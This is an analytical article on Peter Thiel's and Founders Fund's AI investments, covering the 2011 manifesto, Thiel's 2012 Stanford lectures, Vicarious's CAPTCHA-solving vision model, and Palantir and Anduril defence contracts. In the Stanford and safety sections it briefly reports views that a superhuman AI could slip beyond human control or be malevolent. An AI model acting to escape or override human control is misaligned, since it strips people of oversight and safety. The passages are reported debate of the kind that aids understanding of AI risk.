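# Peter Thiel's and Founders Fund's investments in AI companies, from Vicarious to Anthropic

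## Why Founders Fund said it would invest in AI, 2005 to 2012

Peter Thiel is a German-born American investor. He co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir and, according to the Hoover Institution, made the first outside investment in Facebook. In 2005 he set up Founders Fund, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, with Ken Howery and Luke Nosek. Thiel and the firm have invested in artificial intelligence since about 2010. They began with Vicarious, a start-up that set out to build human-like intelligence, and later backed makers of defence software and laboratories that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Founders Fund also lists DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, among its holdings. Over the same years Thiel talked in public about whether anyone would build a machine that could do the full range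 of human intellectual work, usually called strong AI in 2012 and artificial general intelligence, or AGI, today.

A venture capital firm raises a fund, mostly from outside investors, and uses it to buy shares in young private companies. Companies sell these shares in rounds, starting with a seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on. One lead investor sets the terms of a round and usually invests the most. The share price implies a post-money valuation, the value of the whole company including the cash it has just raised. A growth fund buys into private companies that are already large. Founders Fund started small, raising $50 million in 2005, $220 million in 2007, $250 million in 2010 and $625 million in 2011, according to the Wikipedia article *Founders Fund*.

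The firm's case for AI grew out of Thiel's pessimism about other technology. From about 2008, according to Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014), he argued in essays, talks and debates for the "tech stagnation thesis", which holds that technological progress outside computing has slowed since about 1970. *Peter Thiel thinks tech innovation has 'stalled'* (McCullagh, 2011) reports that he granted "insane progress" in computers and the internet but insisted that technology as a whole had "stalled out". His evidence was indirect. He wrote in *National Review* that autumn that economic growth is easier to measure than science, so flat incomes suggest that science has slowed too. In the passage reprinted in Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel*, he made the large concession that other factors might offset the link. *Whither Hence?* (Pollack,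 2011) quotes the same essay's description of computers as "the single great hope for the technological future". A later academic reply, *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025), disputes the idea that progress in computing is a narrow exception. It argues that small advances recombine until they change whole economies, and that the internet and AI are doing so now.

### The manifesto

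Bruce Gibney, then a partner at Founders Fund, turned the thesis into an investment policy in *What happened to the future?*, an essay on the firm's website. People often credit the essay to Thiel, a mistake that Virani (2013) notes and corrects in *Peter Thiel vs the science fiction masters*. The essay opened with a line about Twitter, "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters," which Wang quotes in *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?* Readers were arguing about the essay online on 23 July 2011, although the Wikipedia article dates it to 2017.

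Venture capital's mean and median returns had been negative since 1999, and Gibney blamed the industry's turn from ambitious technology to trivial web businesses. His remedy was to invest "substantially all" of the firm's capital in companies with audacious aims and enormous markets. He argued that modest companies already attract plenty of money, which raises their price, and have no technical barrier to keep rivals out. He also argued that hard problems attract the best engineers. He admitted that he had "no direct evidence" that investing this way would be profitable.

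Gibney discussed AI under machines and software, where he complained that software lagged behind hardware. Chips, storage and data links had improved exponentially, yet computing hardly showed in the productivity statistics. He then listed the shortcomings, from the easiest to fix to the hardest. Data-analysis programs were too arcane for anyone but specialists. Industrial robots numbered fewer than a million, most of them in Japan, and were expensive and inflexible. The hardest goal was "true general artificial intelligence", and nothing close to it existed.

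Gibney argued that whether and when general AI arrived was "less critical for the near future" than whether machines could copy components of human intelligence. Speech recognition already worked reasonably well, and he hoped that visual pattern recognition would follow. He saw opportunities for machine learning in anything from game opponents to Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February. He thought powerful AI, even if it fell short of general, would probably be "one of the most important and lucrative technological advances in history". The computing power existed, but he considered the field "relatively poorly funded". On this argument, AI received little money relative to what success would be worth, and an investor could act on that without predicting when AGI would arrive.

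The essay closes with four marks of a promising company: it is unpopular and therefore cheap, it is difficult to assess, it carries technical risk but not an insurmountable amount, and its technology will be extraordinarily valuable if it succeeds.

AI was clearly unpopular with investors in 2011. One of Vicarious's founders recalled that venture capitalist friends laughed at the idea of a strong-AI start-up. In 2012, Eric Jonas, who ran a young data-analysis company called Prior Knowledge, told Thiel's Stanford class that investors were hard to win over because they had once expected AI to come much more easily. AI companies were also hard to assess. Vicarious's recruiters would ask candidates what test a machine should pass on the way to strong AI, which suggests that the field had not agreed on one.

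The case is weaker on the third mark. A start-up working on speech or vision could show progress and sell it along the way, but nobody could tell which obstacles to general AI were surmountable. One reader of the manifesto objected that a start-up could take on such problems only if "the bones of the technology" were already there. Gibney's emphasis on components doesn't answer this objection. On the fourth mark, value, his claim about AI's worth to the world is easy to accept, but he conceded elsewhere in the essay that great technologies often earn their inventors and investors nothing. Shockley Semiconductor, Fairchild and Intel solved roughly the same technical problems, and only Intel truly prospered.

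Readers soon compared the essay with the portfolio. In *What Happened to the Future?* (2011), a thread the user clay started on the programmers' forum Hacker News, an entrepreneur whom about sixty venture firms had turned down counted 22 consumer internet companies among the firm's holdings and "one or two" in the manifesto's other categories. Facebook was the main example. Another reader estimated that consumer internet companies made up two-thirds of the portfolio. A third reader criticized the essay's economics, pointing out that Gibney had ranked Concorde above the video game Pong as technology, although Pong made a great deal of money and Concorde depended on subsidies.

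The Vicarious founder replied in the same thread that some of the consumer companies had started with larger aims. He gave the example of Slide, which made widgets for social networks but was meant to gather data for predictive analytics on a massive scale. He admitted that Slide fell well short of its aim, as did his own earlier company, which Founders Fund had also backed. The firm kept many of its most interesting investments off the website to keep them secret. Another reader listed ten holdings in harder fields, including SpaceX, Palantir, a robot maker and several genetics companies.

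The founder had taken the firm's money twice, so he had reason to favor it, and nobody outside the firm could check the secret holdings. The critics' count is also flawed, because Gibney's promise was about capital, and a tally of companies counts a small stake in a photo-sharing app the same as a large one in a rocket company. The critics were closer to right about AI. Even the favorable list of ten included no company trying to build general intelligence, and Vicarious was the only one anyone in the thread named.

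### What Thiel said about AI, 2007 to 2012

By then, Thiel had been thinking about superhuman machines as an investor for some years. In September 2007 he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of machines smarter than people. He said things could go extraordinarily well or extraordinarily badly, and that both extremes were larger than people think, according to excerpts in Casnocha (2008). Either there would be "the biggest boom ever" or the technology would probably "blow up the whole world", as *Peter Thiel Explains How to Invest in the Singularity* (2007) records. He concluded that an investor's only real choice is to bet on success, because somebody who correctly predicts the end of the world still makes little money, according to Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017).

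This reasoning is neat but of limited use. If the good outcome has probability *p* and yields a gain *G*, and money is worthless in the bad outcome, the optimist's expected profit is *pG* and the pessimist's is roughly zero. The optimist's bet is therefore better for any *p* above zero. But the argument provides no estimate of *p*, no guidance on timing, and no reason to prefer AI companies to other investments that would rise in a boom. It also assumes *p* is fixed, although an investor who funds the technology may change it.

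Thiel did not at first conclude that he should buy AI companies. According to The New Atlantis, he argued at the 2009 summit that global stability depended on a "Good Singularity". But he had recommended biotech, and when an audience member asked a panel of investors why none of them had mentioned investing in AI, the magazine's correspondent wrote that Thiel "doesn't seem enthused".

By 2012 he was arguing the opposite. That spring he taught a course on start-ups at Stanford, and Blake Masters, who attended, published essays based on his own class notes. Masters warned that the essays were not a transcript, so the wording of the one on class 17, which covered AI, is partly Masters's.

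In Masters's account, Thiel began by arguing that human intelligence is a tiny part of the range that evolution might produce across the universe. AI covers a wider range still, he said, because engineers can build things that evolution cannot. Evolution makes birds, for example, but not supersonic ones with titanium wings. People who picture AI as slightly cleverer than Einstein are assuming, without much reason, that intelligence stops near the top of the human range. An AI could be so far beyond that range that people might find its thinking harder to understand than a mouse would find relativity.

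The danger followed from the size of that range. Most technology gives people steadily more control over the world. AI would do so until it became superhuman, and then "we lose control altogether". People might still trade with a moderately better machine, each side doing what it does best. Thiel doubted that they would trade with one 3,000 times better at everything, since people do not trade with monkeys or mice.

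He said it might still be too early for AI, as it had been for the tablet-like devices of the 1990s and the smartphones of 1999, and that nobody could know in advance. He said there might also be hidden limits, such as the complexity of code, because past some number of lines no programmer can follow what is going on and additions make the program worse. He compared this with a possible limit in biotech, where keeping cells dividing might hold off ageing but cause cancer.

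He then gave three reasons to prefer AI to biotech anyway. First, engineers have more freedom in AI. Biology is like a recipe, where it is hard to tell which step spoiled the cake, while AI is closer to a blueprint that a designer can redraw. Second, AI was unregulated. A new drug took ten years and $1.3 billion, whereas anybody could work on AI in a basement for perhaps a few million. Third, AI was out of fashion. He was nervous that the whole audience at an event in Santa Clara the week before had agreed with his prediction that biology would become an information science.

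The second and third reasons had more to do with conditions in 2012 than with AI itself, and both would weaken as soon as other people came to share Thiel's view. The third is also hard to reconcile with the manifesto, in which Gibney had warned that putting "a minus sign before the conventional wisdom" is only another way of following the crowd. But Thiel told the class that because 92% of the same audience had voted against electric cars, there was one less reason to be pessimistic about them.

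Thiel gave no date for AGI, but said that something like AI might follow in just a few years if computing power began to more than double every 18 months. He left other forecasts to his guests, from Vicarious, Prior Knowledge and Palantir, and pressed them on the field's record of failed promises. He compared waiting for AI to waiting for a suitcase at the airport. For a while, each passing minute makes its arrival more likely, but after that each minute is evidence that the airline has lost it. He also recalled Xanadu, a project to connect the world's computers, which he said began in 1963 and died in 1992, the year before Netscape opened up the internet. His lecture was a case for investing in something unfashionable and possibly enormous, while admitting that the investment could be decades early.

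### Who decides at the firm

Founders Fund's investments don't necessarily reflect Thiel's opinions, because he did not decide on them alone. Axios' *Peter Thiel's Founders Fund isn't really Peter Thiel's Founders Fund* (2020) describes the firm's approval rules. Any two members of the investment team could approve a deal below $1.5 million. Deals between $1.5 million and $5 million needed a partner and one of the three general partners, who were then Thiel, Keith Rabois and Brian Singerman. Deals between $5 million and $10 million needed a partner and two general partners, and larger deals needed two partners and all three general partners. Thiel could therefore veto one of the largest deals but could not approve one alone. The firm reviewed its process twice a year, so the 2020 rules are only a rough guide to how it made decisions in 2011.

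Singerman, who joined in 2008 and has since left to start his own fund, said in a June 2026 interview, Sourcery's *If SpaceX Didn't Work, Founders Fund Wouldn't Exist*, that the strength of the founder accounted for more than 98% of his decision to invest. He read no financial reports and dismissed portfolio management as "nonsense". He saw the job as putting the most money into the best companies at the best price. Thiel held a similar view, and Fortune's *Peter Thiel and the definite future* (2011) reported that he saw hedging across a portfolio as the habit of people who have given up on predicting the future. The partners also invested their own money. Gibney put their share of the capital at about 20%, against an industry convention of 1%. Bloomberg Law's *Thiel's Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026) reported on a $6 billion growth fund, a quarter of which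 came from the firm's own people.

Singerman credits Thiel with hiring colleagues who would contradict him. In a Chinese translation of the interview that 鲍 published in *如果SpaceX失败，这个基金就不存在了*, Singerman adds that a partner who kept arguing for a good idea could persuade Thiel. The Wikipedia article instead describes Thiel as preferring loyal people who think as he does. Several early partners did come from PayPal or the student newspaper he founded at Stanford. Singerman was also looking back on his successful investments and had a new fund to promote.

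If Singerman is even partly right, a stake in an AI company is weak evidence of what anybody at the firm believed about AGI. He says in the same interview that he knew nothing about biotech when he backed the cancer-drug company Stemcentrx, but thought its chief executive was exceptional. The decision to invest also didn't have to start with Thiel. The Vicarious founder wrote in 2011 that "Luke and Brian", evidently Nosek and Singerman, heard his pitch for strong AI and said they wanted to invest.

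## Vicarious: a bet on human-like intelligence, 2010 to 2022

D. Scott Phoenix, the founder whose venture capitalist friends laughed at him, started Vicarious in 2010 with Dileep George. Phoenix went by Scott Brown until 2012. George had earlier co-founded Numenta, another company that took the brain as its model, while finishing a PhD at Stanford.

Phoenix had worked with "Luke and Brian" before they invested in Vicarious. Founders Fund had backed his earlier company, Frogmetrics, which analyzed data from touchscreens. The firm had also made him an entrepreneur in residence, a post that venture firms give to founders who are deciding what to do next.

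The company launched in February 2011. Founders Fund led its first institutional round, according to The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others to develop image recognition* (2012). The other investors included Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Adam D'Angelo, Facebook's former technology chief; and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. In Bloomberg TV's *Scott Brown & Dileep George, Co-Founders, Vicarious Systems* (2012), the transcript of an interview from February of that year, Phoenix would say only that the investors had put in less than $10 million. The round was probably $5 million, the amount listed for the earliest round in Wellfound's *Vicarious AI Funding Information*.

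Good Ventures led the next round, which raised $15 million in August 2012. Moskovitz, who had set up the firm to give all its earnings to a foundation, joined the Vicarious board. Founders Fund also took part, although Babikian's *Vicarious Pulls In $15 Million Of First Round Funding* credited it with the whole sum. In Good Ventures' press release (2012), Thiel said that Vicarious was bringing closer "a future where computers perceive, imagine, and reason just like humans". Investors routinely praise their companies in press releases, so this is weak evidence of what he expected. Still, he praised only the final goal, while Moskovitz added that the "intermediate technologies" would matter too.

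The company's legal name was Vicarious FPC, Inc., where FPC stands for flexible-purpose corporation. Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI* describes this as a type of for-profit California company that pursues a benefit to society even at the expense of profits. The form allowed but did not require the directors to put that benefit first. According to High (2016), in *Vicarious Is The AI Company That Includes Zuckerberg, Bezos, Musk, And Thiel*, they chose to rank social good above investors' returns. This cost Good Ventures little because it was giving its profits away, but it was a real risk for Founders Fund, which invested mostly other people's money.

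### Why begin with vision

George said on Bloomberg TV that Vicarious would first build a system that understood pictures and videos as people do. The system would then interact with its surroundings and learn cause and effect, which he thought could transform robotics in about ten years. Higher-level intelligence would build on that knowledge, and "if everything goes well" human-like intelligence would follow within about 15 years, or by early 2026. Phoenix was a little more cautious in 2013, when he told Scientific American that he did not expect to demonstrate full AI before 2028.

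The founders believed that abstract concepts grow out of experience of the physical world, so a machine would need at least one working sense before it could think. They also expected their work on vision to carry over to other abilities. When an audience member at Thiel's Stanford class asked how much of a vision system would be useful for language or hearing, Phoenix said it depended on whether the cortex uses the same circuit throughout. He cited an experiment in which researchers connected ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the animals could still see. If the cortex does work this way, each new sense would need only adjustments to a master algorithm. But the experiment shows at most that the brain has such an algorithm, not that engineers who get a computer to see have found the same one.

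Thiel asked why anyone should work on strong AI now rather than 10 or 15 years later. Phoenix replied that the computing power was coming anyway. On current trends, he said, the fastest supercomputer in 14 years would perform more operations per second than there are neurons in all living human brains, so people might as well spend the next 13 years deciding what to run on it. (This comparison is loose, because a neuron does far more than one operation's worth of work per second.) He added that hardly anyone else was trying, since academia rewarded small improvements and most companies needed revenue soon.

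This is a better reason for a scientist to start early than for an investor to fund the work. Phoenix argued that the steps towards AI would be worth money in themselves. A program that could recognize any object would be "tremendously valuable", and investors could fund that milestone without writing a blank check for an all-or-nothing result 15 years away. He wasn't worried about imitators either, because somebody who copied the Wright brothers' kite would not know which experiments turn a kite into an airplane. By the time rivals had copied Vicarious's first vision system, he expected the company to have moved on to hearing and language.

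In the autumn of 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network, won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its creators published their method, and other groups quickly improved on it. The first milestone proved as valuable as Phoenix had said, but Vicarious did not own it.

Eric Jonas had given the class a more worried answer about competition. He guessed that between 200 and 2,000 people had the skills and enthusiasm to do the same work as his company, Prior Knowledge. He warned that once somebody showed that a thing was possible, everyone else would have far less searching to do, which is roughly what happened in computer vision. Prior Knowledge used Bayesian statistics, which start from initial probabilities and revise them as data arrive, to find patterns and causes in large data sets. Jonas did not try to copy the brain, about which he said "we understand surprisingly little".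 He thought the time was right because businesses had more data than they could use and could rent computers from Amazon to process it. His goal was also nearer. Within five years, he wanted to build machines that could find things in data that people could not, and that later researchers could use on harder problems.

### How the Recursive Cortical Network works

Vicarious called its vision system the Recursive Cortical Network, or RCN. It borrows selected features of the brain rather than simulating one neuron by neuron. Phoenix told the class that nobody builds a good airplane by giving it feathers, and that the company was looking for the equivalent of the principles of flight. In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) later explained that they considered a feature of the brain worth copying if it matched some regularity in the world and also helped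 an algorithm to learn or draw conclusions. They accepted that the more an algorithm assumes in advance, the less data it needs, but the fewer problems it can solve.

RCN is a generative model, meaning that it contains a description of how objects produce an image, and it recognizes objects by using that description to infer what produced a given image. Roughly, it searches for the scene *S* that maximizes *p*(image | *S*) × *p*(*S*), where the first term measures how well the scene explains the image and the second measures how plausible the scene was before the image was taken into account.

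RCN describes outlines separately from surfaces. In the visual cortex, some columns of cells respond mainly to edges at particular angles and others to patches of surface. People can also recognize a rainbow-colored banana or a chair made of ice the first time they see one, which suggests that they store shape separately from appearance. Most images consist of smooth regions separated by sharp boundaries. In RCN, neighboring patches of surface tend to look alike unless an outline runs between them, so the network can fill the shape of a banana with any color.

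The outlines form a hierarchy in which small pieces of contour combine into larger pieces and eventually into whole objects. Each piece can shift a little, which lets the network recognize a stretched or bent letter. Sideways links between neighboring pieces make them shift together. Without those links, a model flexible enough to recognize a badly bent A would also recognize unconnected strokes as an A.

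When RCN receives an image, the network's parts pass messages up and down the hierarchy about which features are probably present, until they settle on a set of objects that explains the picture. If two letters overlap and one of them accounts for a stroke, that stroke no longer counts as evidence for the other, an effect statisticians call explaining away. The same procedure can name an object, trace its edges or work out which part of it lies behind something else, whereas many vision systems need a separately trained network for each task.

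RCN needs few examples because so much of this structure is built in before training. After learning a letter in isolation, it can find that letter in a crowded scene without having seen it in every color and on every background. But engineers have to choose the structure, and their choices work best for objects with clear outlines.

### The CAPTCHA results

The first public test was the CAPTCHA, the puzzle of distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated programs. Vicarious (2013) announced that October that its software solved CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others with success rates of up to 90%. By the usual standard, a CAPTCHA is useless if software can solve it 1% of the time. The company claimed in the announcement's headline that it had passed a first Turing test. Phoenix contrasted the method with IBM's Watson and deep neural networks, which he said relied on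 "brute force".

Vicarious released a video but no paper, and researchers were wary. Luis von Ahn, who co-invented the CAPTCHA, told Scientific American he had received as many as 50 such claims in a decade. Yann LeCun, then at New York University, pointed out that other groups had impressive results from brain-inspired vision systems and had published them on shared benchmarks, so anyone could compare them. Even Nils Nilsson, who had taught George at Stanford, said it was probably a good advance "but I would need to know more".

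George answered that publishing makes researchers think only a year ahead, to the next paper, while Vicarious wanted to make longer bets. Phoenix added that they did not want to help spammers. George's reason is a fair one for not publishing often, but a company that announces a number should still give outsiders a way to check it.

Vicarious did so four years later. George, Lehrach, Kansky and colleagues (2017), in *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, described the method in the journal *Science*, and the company released a version of the code. Its own summary, Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017), gives the accuracy of one model on four kinds of CAPTCHA:

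| CAPTCHA | Solved by a single RCN model |
|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA (Google) | 66.6% |
| BotDetect | 64.4% |
| Yahoo | 57.4% |
| PayPal | 57.1% |

The 2013 claim of 90% accuracy held only when the researchers tuned a model to one style of CAPTCHA. The general version was noticeably less accurate, but still accurate enough to defeat every CAPTCHA on the list.

The more important finding was that RCN needed far less training data. On a benchmark of text in photographs, it beat deep neural networks while using 300 times less. Science Friday's *Could This AI Mean the Death of CAPTCHA* reported a larger advantage, around 5,000 times fewer training images, so the ratio depends on the test and on the system RCN is compared with. When the researchers moved the letters of a CAPTCHA slightly further apart, the accuracy of a conventional deep network dropped sharply, while RCN could still read them. Vicarious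 made the images for the spacing test itself and picked a weakness that RCN was designed to avoid, but the weakness was real, and a person would barely notice the change.

George had argued in 2013 that an algorithm that solved vision in general would already be a general AI. Reading distorted letters is a long way from that, and Vicarious conceded in its 2017 summary that RCN still could not recognize the letter A as fluidly as a human reader. The company also warned against mistaking the successes of deep learning for progress towards general intelligence. But it had backed the wrong method for that goal, since the general models that OpenAI and Anthropic later built are deep networks trained on enormous amounts of data, much closer to what Phoenix had called brute force than to RCN.

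### What the founders thought about safety

Thiel had told his Stanford class that people would lose control of a superhuman AI, and he asked his guests how dangerous the technology was. Phoenix said that intelligence was separate from moral intuition. A machine might make accurate predictions without being able to judge whether anything was good or bad. Such a machine would be an oracle, as harmless or harmful as the person consulting it. He said that people confuse intelligence with volition, and that "intelligence without volition is just information". He thought a sudden takeoff, like Skynet's in the *Terminator* films, was unlikely. He expected AI to make large gains in a few areas, society to adjust, and the cycle to repeat. He still wanted researchers to treat the work with the reverence due to bombs or super-viruses.

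Many people who worry about AI also start from the premise that intelligence is separate from morality. If a machine can be very capable without any moral sense, making it more capable will not make it kinder. Phoenix's reassurance depends on the machine having no aims and taking no actions, but George had already said that the system would go on to interact with its surroundings, and the company ended up building robots.

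Jonas was more flippant, saying he worried more about when his company would be cash-flow positive. He conceded that a human-level mind in a box would not care about people's welfare and could be malevolent. But he thought the limits of computation might contain it, the danger was a matter for the next generation, and nobody had shown that an AI could build a better AI.

Thiel also donated to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI, and readers of *LessWrong*, a forum popular with its supporters, asked how he reconciled this with owning part of Vicarious. In *[LINK] Strong AI Startup Raises $15M* they suggested that he saw the institute as a hedge, that a stake gave him influence over the company, or that he thought AGI was too far off to matter. One suggested that he hadn't reconciled them. A minority stake would have given him limited influence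 at best, and Moskovitz, not Thiel, joined the board in 2012. Elon Musk, who invested in 2014, said publicly that he did so to keep an eye on AI because it might turn out to be dangerous, and that he was not looking for a return.

### Robots, and the sale to Alphabet

Musk joined a $40 million round in March 2014, alongside Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher. The venture firm Formation 8 led the round, according to VCPost's *Mark Zuckerberg and Ashton Kutcher invest $40M in stealthy AI startup Vicarious* (2014). Vicarious (2020) lists Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Marc Benioff of Salesforce among those who added money to the round. Investors now took AI seriously, and Founders Fund was one of many backers of Vicarious.

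That November the Swiss engineering group ABB invested $12 million in Vicarious. Tobe (2014, *ABB invests in AI startup Vicarious*) reported that ABB wanted help with machine learning for robots and with getting robots and people to work together. Phoenix still had larger ambitions, and told Mangalindan (2015, *In development*) that robots with the company's software might one day clean up the Fukushima reactor, treat Ebola patients or build on Mars.

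In 2012 Vicarious described its product as software that could "think and learn like a human". When Khosla Ventures led a $50 million round in 2017, Vicarious was developing "general intelligence for robots". By 2022 it was selling complete robotic systems that packed goods, stacked pallets and assembled kits of parts, according to Craft's *Vicarious*. Customers could also pay for the robots as a service. Phoenix had promised in 2012 that work toward AI would produce things to sell. It did so about a decade later, in a business where the company had to compete on the price and reliability of warehouse work.

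Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious in 2022 and made it part of Intrinsic, its robotics software business. George and the research team went to DeepMind, another former Founders Fund holding. VCDir's *Scott Phoenix* calls Vicarious "one of the first successful AI startups", but neither side announced a price, so it is hard to say how well its investors did.

The amount Vicarious raised is uncertain. Wellfound gives a total of $122 million, which is the sum of the five rounds whose size it lists ($5 million, $15 million, $40 million, $12 million and $50 million). Intrinsic's *D. Scott Phoenix* gives a total of more than $250 million. The higher figure could well be right, since Wellfound also lists a round of undisclosed size, but it comes from a biography of the man who raised the money.

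Founders Fund's stake was small by its standards. The 2011 and 2012 rounds raised less than $25 million in total from Founders Fund and several other investors, while the firm had raised $875 million for its 2010 and 2011 funds. Its return cannot be calculated because the amount it invested, the sale price and its share of the proceeds are not public. That share would have shrunk each time Vicarious sold new stock, and later investors often have the right to get their money back before earlier ones receive anything. If Alphabet paid less than Vicarious had raised, Founders Fund may have recovered very little. If it paid several times as much, the firm probably did well, since it bought its first shares when they were cheapest. But even a tenfold return on the whole $25 million would have been only $250 million, less than a third of what the two funds had raised.

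## Software that assists people, and AI for defence, 2012 to 2026

Founders Fund put far more money into AI that assists people than into attempts to build a thinking machine. Bob McGrew, the third guest at Thiel's Stanford class, worked on the assistive kind as director of engineering at Palantir. Thiel described Palantir's approach as intelligence augmentation, in which software does the heavy computation and people supply the concepts and make the final judgment.

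### People and machines as trading partners

Thiel offered the class two ways of thinking about machines that displace workers, according to Masters's notes, which the GitHub user harperreed collected in *Notes Essays—Peter Thiel's CS183*. The Luddite view is that machines are bad and people should destroy them before the machines destroy people. The other view, named after the economist David Ricardo, treats a machine like a foreign country that makes something cheaply. If China can build cars for less, Americans gain by buying them, even though some people in Detroit lose their jobs and have to retrain. Thiel thought AI could work the same way, because people and computers are good at such different things.

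Ricardo's argument is stronger than that. Trade can pay even when one side is better at everything, because what matters is how much of one task each side gives up to do another. Economists call this comparative advantage. Suppose that investigating a suspicious payment takes one batch of sifted records and one judgment about what they mean:

| | Batches sifted in an hour | Or judgments made in an hour | What one judgment costs |
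|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 1 | 4 | a quarter of a batch |
| Machine | 100 | 5 | 20 batches |

Working separately, the analyst can finish 0.8 cases an hour and the machine about 4.8, or about 5.6 in total. If the analyst only makes judgments, while the machine does all the sifting and spends its remaining time on judgments, they finish about 8.6 cases an hour. The machine is better at both tasks, but each judgment the analyst makes gives the machine time to sift another 20 batches.

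Thiel doubted that a machine 3,000 times better at everything would trade with people, but the size of the gap doesn't defeat Ricardo's argument. A machine exactly 3,000 times better at every task would gain nothing from trade, but only because it would face the same trade-offs between tasks as the analyst. The same would be true of a machine exactly twice as good. A real machine would have a bigger lead in some tasks than in others, so there would still be gains from specializing.

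The gain might be very small, though. If the machine is 3,000 times better at judgment and even further ahead at sifting, an hour of the analyst's judgments saves the machine 1.2 seconds. If it spends longer than that explaining the cases and checking the answers, it does better alone. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee anybody a living. If the machine costs $30 an hour to run and its owner can rent more of them, 1.2 seconds of its time costs one cent, so nobody would pay the analyst more than a cent an hour. Ricardo also assumed that each country keeps its own land and workers, whereas people and machines would compete for the same land and electricity. Thiel was right that the Luddites have a point in the extreme case, but the reasons are transaction costs and competition for resources.

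### McGrew's case for Palantir

The gap was much narrower in 2012. Thiel's example was fraud at PayPal. People could not check millions of transactions, and computers could not keep up because the fraudsters kept changing their methods. PayPal did best when computers narrowed down the transactions and people made the final decision.

McGrew applied the same reasoning to terrorism. A program that found terrorists unaided would have to think like one, and he guessed that such a program was about 20 years away. He said computers were good at processing data and matching patterns, but "really bad" at coming up with a concept when they had no model of the problem. Palantir's engineers therefore watched what analysts did, asked what they were not very good at, and wrote software for those parts of the job. McGrew called strong AI high-hanging and perhaps impossible fruit, and augmentation medium-hanging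 fruit. Even with the easier goal, Palantir took three years to find a paying customer.

McGrew also used chess as an example. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but McGrew said that decent players working with computers could beat both people and computers playing alone. He thought that if the partnership was best even in chess, where the rules are completely specified, it would surely be best in data analysis.

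The chess example is out of date, because programs are now so strong that a decent player who overrules one usually makes its play worse. Teams of people and computers were best only for a period, after computers had caught up with people and before they became far stronger. The same could happen in data analysis, though chess is an imperfect guide because fraudsters and terrorists hide information and change their methods. Another reason to keep people involved, regardless of who is better at the task, is that somebody has to answer for an arrest or an air strike.

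### Strong AI as a problem for the next century

Thiel developed the argument in a chapter of *Zero to One* (2014) called "Man and Machine". He and Masters based the book on the course. According to Shortform's *Humans and Technology*, a summary of the chapter, Thiel didn't rule out strong AI but thought it so far beyond existing technology that it was not worth worrying about in the 21st century. Shortform recounts one of his examples, a Google supercomputer that scanned 10 million YouTube videos in 2012 and learned to identify a cat with 75% accuracy. Small children find this easy, but the example reflects the state of the technology in 2012 more than the limits of computers in general. AlexNet won its image-recognition contest that same year.

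By the time the book came out, Founders Fund had invested in Vicarious twice. It is consistent for an investor to buy a small stake in something that will probably fail. Thiel's more hopeful remarks in 2012, to his class and in the Vicarious press release, are harder to reconcile with the book. Either he had become more skeptical in two years, or he had been talking up an investment. The book's view also suited Palantir, which sold the kind of software he was recommending.

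### What Palantir and Anduril sell

Thiel has a personal interest in Palantir as a co-founder, and Founders Fund separately lists the company among its holdings. Palantir's military products include TITAN, the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, which connects sensors in space with equipment that ground troops carry (Udinmwen, 2026, *The US Army is turning TITAN into production hardware*). In September 2026 the US Army placed $192 million of orders with Palantir and Anduril and expected eight systems within 18 months (Lawrence, 2026, *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*).

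Founders Fund is even closer to Anduril, which one of the fund's partners, Trae Stephens, helped to start. Stephens met Palmer Luckey in 2014 at a Founders Fund retreat on an island in British Columbia, according to Contrary Research. Luckey, then 22, had just sold Oculus, a virtual-reality company the fund had also invested in, to Facebook. The two men founded Anduril in 2017 with Brian Schimpf, Matt Grimm and Joseph Chen. Stephens is both Anduril's executive chairman and a general partner at Founders Fund, so he has an interest on both sides whenever the fund buys Anduril shares.

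Anduril pays for its own research and sells the resulting products to the government, while older contractors rely on taxpayers' money to develop theirs, as Mathews (2025) describes in *With massive funding round and $31 billion valuation*. Funding its own research helps explain why the company has needed so much capital, and it leaves investors with the risk that nobody buys the product. Anduril makes drones, anti-drone defences, radar systems, missile engines, soldiers' headsets and seabed sensors.

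Many of these products run on Lattice, Anduril's AI software for command and control. Lattice is also the basis of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control program, which is meant to let commanders share data and make decisions quickly. Every sensor, application and weapon would use one common data layer, so the Army could add a new one without rebuilding the rest. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril's data layer over Lockheed Martin's after the two companies had spent nearly a year developing rival systems. In October it awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, according to Lawrence's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026).

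The Army's senior leaders said a large test in the Mojave Desert that July was a success. But the hardware worked poorly in the heat, and soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. They also had to deal with new drones that were not yet connected to the network.

Software that helps a commander decide fits Thiel's idea of augmentation better than autonomous aircraft do. In June 2026 the Air Force gave Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build its first drone "wingmen", while six other companies compete to develop the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). A drone wingman assists the pilot it flies with, but it also does a job that would otherwise need a second pilot.

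Founders Fund has invested in every Anduril round. In June 2025 it led a $2.5 billion round that valued the company at $30.5 billion. It put in $1 billion, its largest check ever and fifty times what all investors together had put into Vicarious's first two rounds. In May 2026 Anduril raised another $5 billion at a valuation of $61 billion. Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz led that round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026). Founders Fund planned to add about $624 million, which would bring its total to at least $2.6 billion, according to The Information's *Founders Fund Takes a Bigger Bite of Anduril*.

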